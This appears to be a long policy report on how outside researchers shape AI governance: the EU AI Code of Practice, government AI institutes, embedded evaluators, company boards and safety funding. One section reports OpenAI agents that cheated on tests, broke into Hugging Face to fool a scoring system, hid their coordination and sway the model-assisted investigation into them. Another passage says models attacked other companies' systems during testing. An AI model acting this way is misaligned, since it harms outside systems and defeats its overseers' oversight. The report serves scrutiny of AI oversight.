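The chairs had to turn comments from about a thousand participants into a text that companies could follow. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes the first as a raw attempt full of open questions, and the second as twice as long and much more detailed, with performance indicators. Participants had until 15 January, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second draft.

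The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, had two commitments for all general-purpose models and sixteen more for those with systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the draft drew so much criticism that work on the Code paused while the Commission consulted the providers. The Code missed its May deadline and came out on 10 July with twelve commitments. The drafters had merged some commitments, so the drop from eighteen does not by itself mean that the Code became weaker.

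Developers complained that the Code went beyond the law. In a confidential paper on the second draft, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. In July, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, still found the final text too prescriptive. It accepted that the safety measures were simpler but thought the rules on copyright complaints were worse.

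Civil society groups thought the drafters had given in to the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, interviewed participants and analysed lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

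The evidence for unequal access is strong because the AI Office announced it at the start. In its call for participants, the Office promised providers their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, on top of the meetings open to everyone. It justified this by describing providers as the Code's main addressees, and said it would share minutes with the other participants. It is harder to establish how much these workshops changed the text, since companies also made their case in public and some of their objections may have been right.

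Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported that on 9 July a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) protested against the "last-minute removal" of key parts, including public transparency. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the MEPs complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

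The third draft had a separate commitment to public transparency. The final Code keeps a duty to publish summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, but places it within a broader commitment on documentation and limits it to cases where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The MEPs blamed the Commission for allowing the late changes, but the published drafts do not show whether a chair or an official made them.

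### Approval and enforcement

The chairs could write the Code but not put it into effect. The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, had to judge whether it was adequate. If they had rejected it, the Commission could have set common rules itself. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Board assessed the Code separately and also found it adequate.

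The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the copyright chapter has five measures, one of which requires companies to respect website owners' objections when collecting training data. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a company to maintain a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, what security it has, and when it expects its models to reach higher levels of risk.

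By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way.

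The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions fall short.

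The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions.

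The AI Office contacted several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both had admitted their models attacked other companies' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

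The Office still draws on academics for help with enforcement. Besides the Scientific Panel, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories. GovAI's Alan Chan began contributing to discussions on that code in 2025.

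### Do unelected experts set the rules?

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were not elected. Before the AI Office chose them, an opinion article published by Euronews (2024) called them "de facto pen holders" and urged the office to select them on merit. Defenders of such arrangements reply that officials keep the final decision. The Code's treatment of fundamental rights shows how that can work.

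The AI Act defines systemic risks as including serious negative effects on fundamental rights. In the third draft of the code of practice, however, the experts let companies decide whether to assess and reduce several risks to rights and democracy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object that this had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They objected partly on the legal ground that a voluntary code should not make optional what the Act requires.

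The final Code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led the Act through Parliament, said in July that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights. The Commission now includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address.

Benifei had an incentive to claim credit, and the drafting records do not show who wrote the new wording. But the order of events supports the defenders' reply. The experts made a choice, elected politicians objected, and the Commission approved a text closer to what the politicians wanted. The MEPs had no formal power over the Code, so they had to persuade the Commission.

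The MEPs could object effectively because they knew what the Act said about rights. Fewer politicians could tell whether a company's tests for cyberattack capabilities are good enough, so the experts' wording on such questions is more likely to survive unchanged. The timetable also helped the drafters, because the final Code appeared 23 days before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. Officials could have rejected it, but companies would then have had neither a code nor common rules to follow.

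In this case, the MEPs and campaigners mostly criticised the Commission rather than the experts, accusing it of letting companies influence the text in private. Clearer records would help to answer complaints about both. If the AI Office had published each late change with its author and the reason for it, readers could have judged whether experts, officials or companies were responsible.

### The British and American AI security institutes

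Outside researchers contributed to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly by going to work for the government. In 2021, before the institute existed, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and gave it its present name in 2025.

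Two drafters of the EU Code had helped build the British institute. Rajkumar, who had earlier done AI research in Montreal, co-founded it while he was a senior policy adviser to the technology secretary. Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at DeepMind, helped build its technical research team and a team that tested how well AI systems act on their own. Both could therefore bring experience from a government testing body to the Code's sections on risk assessment and safeguards.

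The Biden administration announced an American institute in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2024 the department appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems behaving as humans intend. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

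These careers show that researchers helped the two institutes start work quickly, but they are weaker evidence that researchers caused the institutes to exist. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to lead on AI safety and was about to host a summit on it. But his government would have had trouble staffing an institute within months without people who knew how to test models.

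### California's expert group

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom set up an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and released the final version in June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was one of the report's lead writers while also serving as a vice-chair for the EU Code, so he was working on transparency in both California and the EU.

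The California Report on Frontier AI Policy favoured more disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It took no position on any bill. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53, which had until then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing, and cited the report as a basis for them.

This commissioned study had an unusually direct effect, but SB 1047 had already contained safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The group's main contribution may have been to make such measures acceptable to a governor who had vetoed a stricter version. Legislators also left out part of what the experts favoured. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and large developers only have to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

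### Advice to international bodies

Governments borrow from international organisations' recommendations on AI, although these are usually not binding. The EU, for example, based the AI Act's definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's. A researcher who advises such an organisation may therefore influence several countries' rules at once.

GovAI's Jonas Freund, in collaboration with the OECD, led a survey of experts on thresholds for advanced AI systems. Respondents generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds together. This is useful evidence of what experts want, but people who might be invited to help set the thresholds are not neutral judges of who should do so. GovAI also lent two people to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, and Anderljung belonged to its expert group on the future of AI.

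A team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, helped the International Telecommunication Union with its 2025 report on AI governance. The union is the United Nations agency for digital technology, and its members include nearly every country, many of which have no AI institute to consult. These governments may find a survey of what others are doing more useful than a detailed proposal for regulating developers based in other countries. The report is not binding, so its influence depends on whether officials choose to use it.

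### Washington in 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the EU Code, in which the law gives outside experts a role. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model review, the test for cyberattack capabilities is classified, so researchers without a security clearance cannot check whether it measures the right things. They can still publish their own tests, or advise the agencies if asked.

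In September the president and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord is voluntary. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Someone still has to decide what the auditors should examine. In 2025 GovAI published a framework for outside reviews of companies' safety practices, and it planned more research on auditing for 2026. This work is relevant to the accord, but no link between them is documented.

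A draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would, if passed, give Congress a larger part in AI policy. No research organisation has a documented role in writing the draft, the June order or the accord. Think-tank staff may well have spoken to the people who wrote them, since such conversations are routine in Washington, but this would not show that the staff influenced the texts.

US voters will elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress will meet in January. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and a member will have to reintroduce it. New members will also hire staff, many of whom will know little about AI. GovAI recruited two visiting researchers in 2025 to work on US policy, in preparation for more American demand for advice.

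## Working with AI developers

Outside researchers who want to know how a developer tests its unreleased models usually have to ask the developer. The EU's AI Office can now demand such information, but research institutes cannot, so they have to offer something in return. Researchers who work with a developer may see documents and models that are not public, and the company may adopt what they propose. The developer gets specialist advice and can tell critics that outsiders have looked at its work. However, researchers who criticise a company harshly may not be invited back, and a company that shares too much may have its trade secrets or mistakes published.

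### Advice on safety frameworks

The idea of a safety framework came largely from ARC Evals, the testing team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which by 2023 had run informal tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposed that developers name in advance the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, test for them during training, and stop if they appeared before better protections were ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. ARC Evals became a separate non-profit called METR, which is now a leading third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests developers' models or checks their safety practices.

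GovAI mostly helps companies improve frameworks they already have or are drafting. It listed advising on the design and use of these frameworks among its main policy activities for 2025, and its researchers gave companies feedback on them. In its account of this work, GovAI does not name the companies or describe what they changed as a result. Companies may share drafts only if GovAI keeps them confidential. But without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether GovAI made a framework stricter or only helped a company to word it better.

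GovAI's published proposals are easier to judge. One is the third-party compliance review, in which an outside body checks whether a company is keeping the promises in its framework. For example, if a company had promised to test each model before its staff used it widely, the reviewer could compare the dates of the test records with the date staff got access, and interview the people responsible. Companies worry that reviewers will leak secrets, cost money and embarrass them. The review is also limited, because a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

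GovAI researchers also criticised rules that let a company relax its safeguards because of a rival's release. OpenAI adopted such a rule in April 2025, which applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for it is that an attacker could use the rival's model instead, so by keeping its safeguards the company would lose customers and protect few people.

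Small increases in risk add up. Suppose each company may release a model that raises total risk by no more than a tenth. After five such releases, total risk can reach 1.1^5, or about 1.6, times its original level, although no company broke the rule. Each company also has to judge its rivals' models from outside, and has a commercial reason to conclude that they are dangerous.

Outsiders can best tell whether a company took advice when the adviser publishes its recommendations and the company answers them in writing. This partly happened in 2025, when METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR (2025) noted that OpenAI's documentation for the model listed which recommendations the company had applied and why. METR had also recommended clear criteria for OpenAI's danger thresholds, and it described the company's response partly by comparing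 OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR reported that its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a chance to see what the advice had changed.

GovAI has proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. Anyone can compare a company's model reports with the standard, which provides a different way to check for GovAI's influence. If the reports came closer to the standard over time, that would be only modest evidence of influence, because the company might have had other reasons to disclose more.

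### Papers with company co-authors

Researchers at institutes and companies also write papers together. In May 2025, for example, Sam Manning of GovAI and four others published *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*. Two of the four, Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, were at OpenAI when they published the original 2023 study with Manning and the economist Daniel Rock. That study counted a task as exposed to language models if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the tasks.

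The 2025 paper combined those ratings with data on how many people American companies employ in each occupation. According to GovAI's summary, an average of 17% of a company's tasks are directly exposed to language models, rising to 47% if the company partly builds the models into its other software.

OpenAI sells language models, so it benefits if companies believe that the models could speed up nearly half of their work. But the same figure could alarm workers and politicians, so it is unclear which result the company would have preferred. Rock also has an interest, as a co-founder of Workhelix, which advises companies on where to use AI. The employee counts came from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, so another team could buy them, rate the tasks again without GPT-4 and check whether the result holds.

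GovAI's annual report lists the paper's five authors without their employers, so a reader who finds the paper there would not learn of its connection to OpenAI. Naming employers would still not show whether a company paid for the work or could have stopped its publication. METR disclosed more about OpenAI's role in its review of gpt-oss. It said that OpenAI had reviewed the text, described the one material edit that resulted, and gave OpenAI's reason for it.

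*Frontier AI Regulation*, some of whose authors worked for AI developers, includes a disclaimer that not every author agreed with every claim. This protected the authors, but it also meant that readers could not tell which proposals the developers' employees supported.

### Seats in company governance

In late 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, invited Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, to replace him on OpenAI's board. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the directors' duty was to its mission rather than to investors.

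In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. It examined costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if they proved insincere. One case contrasted OpenAI, whose launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had drawn criticism over safety and ethics, with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot. Altman reportedly complained that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a rival, and that it could cause problems while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's data collection.

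On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Four days later he and the board agreed on his return, and Toner left the board. The paper was a source of tension, but there is little reason to think it caused the dismissal. When Toner explained the decision in 2024, she accused Altman of misleading the board several times about safety processes and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

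Altman's objection was reasonable, since readers may assume that a director who criticises a company is using inside knowledge. But a CSET researcher who had to avoid criticising OpenAI could hardly write honestly about AI companies. Disclosing both roles would not have removed the conflict. If Toner's account is right, her board seat also gave her less information than an outsider would expect, and the directors could not uphold their most important decision.

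Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets outsiders with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. The trust's design gives these trustees the right to choose a majority over time. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Several trustees have come from research organisations. Jason Matheny, one of the first, was both a trustee and president of RAND when it advised the White House on Biden's 2023 executive order, whose reporting rules applied to developers such as Anthropic. He stepped down as a trustee that December to avoid possible conflicts over policy. Christiano left in April 2024, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute.

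Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, joined in January 2026. Seven months earlier, he and his co-leads had finished the California report that Senator Scott Wiener used for SB 53, a law that covers Anthropic.

The chief executives of CNAS and Carnegie help to oversee Anthropic as trustees, while their think tanks publish research on policies that affect the company and its competitors. Their analysts may therefore hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and a rule against owning shares does not address this conflict. The think tanks could reduce it by disclosing the connection in every relevant paper and keeping the trustee out of decisions about that work.

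### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to try to find out how to fool the automated scoring system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

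OpenAI invited outside investigators. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR published their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. In a post of 28 July, METR had already described what access a thorough investigation of such an incident might need. Its approach included reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

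The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The company first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three investigators therefore had at most 18 working days inside the company between them.

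The investigators could not read the material themselves in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which was "very credulous". The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it. More time on site would have let people check more of the analysis by hand, though probably never most of it.

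OpenAI's control over the wording is less well documented than its control over access. The 91-page report did include unflattering findings, including that the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. OpenAI published its own 38-page report at the same time. It covered the full two months in less depth, and it is the only public account of most of that period.

### Embedded evaluators

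Before 2026, outside testers usually had a short period with a model that was nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. ARC Evals warned at the time that it could not reliably judge GPT-4 without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. Some people still mistook such tests for official oversight, and METR later had to explain that it had no formal role as an auditor.

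METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are safe enough, went further. In a pilot described by METR (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions, and both sides revised their texts. For the February 2026 report, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The reviewers still depended on what Anthropic chose to send.

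An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes the case for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their answers less informative.

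On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". In the following weeks both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR responded by publicly proposing private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access.

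Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The six cannot pass what they learn to METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

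Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays for its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

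OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October cast doubt on the pledge. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI denied this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

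OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
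| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Contact with staff mostly restricted to those OpenAI approves |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but its arrangement looks more like a research contract than an audit.

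The rules on interviews show that these terms give Apollo far less access than an employee has. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem privately would therefore have to reveal themselves to OpenAI. Even after an approved interview, Apollo cannot publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

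Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discuss problems. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

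OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because evaluators who also work at Anthropic could carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic faced the same problem, but it withholds only a few categories of information, including its architecture.

Altman's pledge therefore remains unmet. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, though Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. Even so, OpenAI's assessors have useful rights. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluator's right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. If the evaluator uses that right, readers will at least know which questions it could not answer.

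Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, while both developers chose their evaluators and made the commitment voluntarily. Neither pledge obliges a company to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight in development decisions.

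### Developers' own institutes and fellowships

Developers have also begun to do more of the work that outside institutes do. In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, bringing together its teams that study dangerous capabilities, effects on society, and economics. GovAI also studies dangerous capabilities and economic effects, but it does not have Anthropic's records of how people use Anthropic's models. In April OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship, which pays outside researchers to work on safety for several months from September. It competes more directly with the programmes of MATS and other technical organisations than with GovAI's fellowship, which is mostly about policy.

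Research done inside an AI company can be excellent, and the company's data may make it better than anything an outsider could produce, but the company decides whether to publish it. An economist at GovAI who found that a developer's products were destroying jobs would not need that developer's permission to publish the finding.

In-house teams also give researchers another place to work. Graduates of GovAI's 2025 fellowships have gone to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one of its one-year scholars left for Microsoft. GovAI's one-year posts pay well for a think tank, but developers can offer far more in salary and shares. GovAI still benefits when people leave, because a former fellow inside a company may ask GovAI's researchers for advice or explain how the company makes decisions. But it loses the years of experience that employers in this field say are hardest to hire.

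Some evaluators can now compete better for staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly six times what GovAI spent in the whole of 2025. More funding will not solve every staffing problem, however. Developers often pay employees partly in shares, and under Anthropic's standard nobody who owns shares in a company should evaluate it. A researcher who joins Anthropic and later returns to an institute would have to sell any Anthropic shares before joining a team embedded at the company. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Such rules protect independence, but they also shrink the small group of people who know a developer well enough to examine it.

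## Funding, shared networks and independence

Most AI policy research organisations sell little or nothing and depend on foundations, governments, companies and wealthy individuals, any of whom may care what the research finds. Anthropic has a rule against evaluators owning its shares, but grants usually pay evaluators' salaries, and the people who make those grants may own shares.

### Who pays

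Private philanthropy pays for most research on severe risks from AI, and Coefficient Giving is the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient has given away $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. About half of the 2026 total goes to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

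In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. The AI policy news site Transformer quotes the appeal in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

GovAI lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders for 2025, along with many donors on giving platforms, but does not state how much each gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Cambridge's existential risk centre. Longview advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can contribute to.

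The funders' announcements and grant databases give figures for individual institutes.

| Institute | Funder | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (security and AI safety) | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | January 2019 |
| CNAS (geopolitics-focused) | Open Philanthropy | $5.1 million over three years | July 2022 |
| GovAI (risk-focused) | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | December 2021 |
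| Ada Lovelace Institute (accountability-focused) | Nuffield Foundation | £5 million over five years | 2018 |

The Ada Lovelace Institute started with money from the Nuffield Foundation, whose wealth came from the car maker William Morris rather than from a technology fortune. The other three grants came from a single other funder, although the institutes began with different questions.

Defence think tanks also take money from governments and arms makers. In a 2020 study for the Center for International Policy, Ben Freeman added up what leading American think tanks had received from the US government and defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. RAND received more than $1 billion, nearly all of it from the government. CNAS received at least $8.9 million, or about $1.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for AI work at CNAS was worth about $1.7 million a year, more than the annual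 average Freeman found from the government and contractors combined.

CNAS and CSIS also publish lists of corporate donors, which have included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Microsoft. Epoch AI, which works only on AI and tracks its progress, accepts money from large developers.

### Charities, advocacy groups and political committees

American law treats research institutes and campaign groups very differently, though newspapers often describe them as parts of one AI safety lobby. The first two types below are named after sections of the tax code.

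| | Research charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy non-profit, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying for laws | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Campaigning for or against candidates | Banned | Allowed if it is not the main activity | Unlimited, but separate from the candidate's campaign |
| Must name its donors publicly | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
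| Example | GovAI's American charity | Public First Action | Leading the Future |

Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that the group could use the gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence whether any candidate is elected.

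Public First Action also passes money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of this money came from donors other than Anthropic, and the group will not name them. In May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), Dario Amodei gave the nonpartisan super PAC $1 million of his own money, which it can spend on elections.

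The restriction on Anthropic's gifts keeps that money out of candidates' races, but the gifts can still free other money for them. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million from other donors on public education. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group could use that gift for the planned work and move up to $20 million of the older money to super PACs, within the limits on its campaigning. It is not known whether this happened at Public First Action, because its full accounts are not public.

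Leading the Future, the rival network, wants a single national approach to AI regulation and has spent heavily against some supporters of stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported in February 2026 that the network planned to spend up to $125 million on that year's elections. Its donors are public because it is a super PAC. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz $25 million each. But the network's advocacy non-profit, Build American AI, does not name its donors.

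OpenAI says it has never funded Leading the Future and does not direct it. But in May the head of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was "just one of" four entities funding his project. Leading the Future and OpenAI denied this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network but says he is no longer involved.

The two networks took opposite sides when Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent millions against him and an affiliate of Public First Action supported him, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. He lost. Leading the Future later endorsed the Act, so its spending against Bores did not predict its eventual position on the law.

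A research charity could not have joined that fight, but its staff could have donated their own money. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the super PACs on Public First Action's side. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Such donations are legal, and anyone can find them in the Federal Election Commission's records. They are also relevant to readers of the donor's research, just as a gift from Brockman would be.

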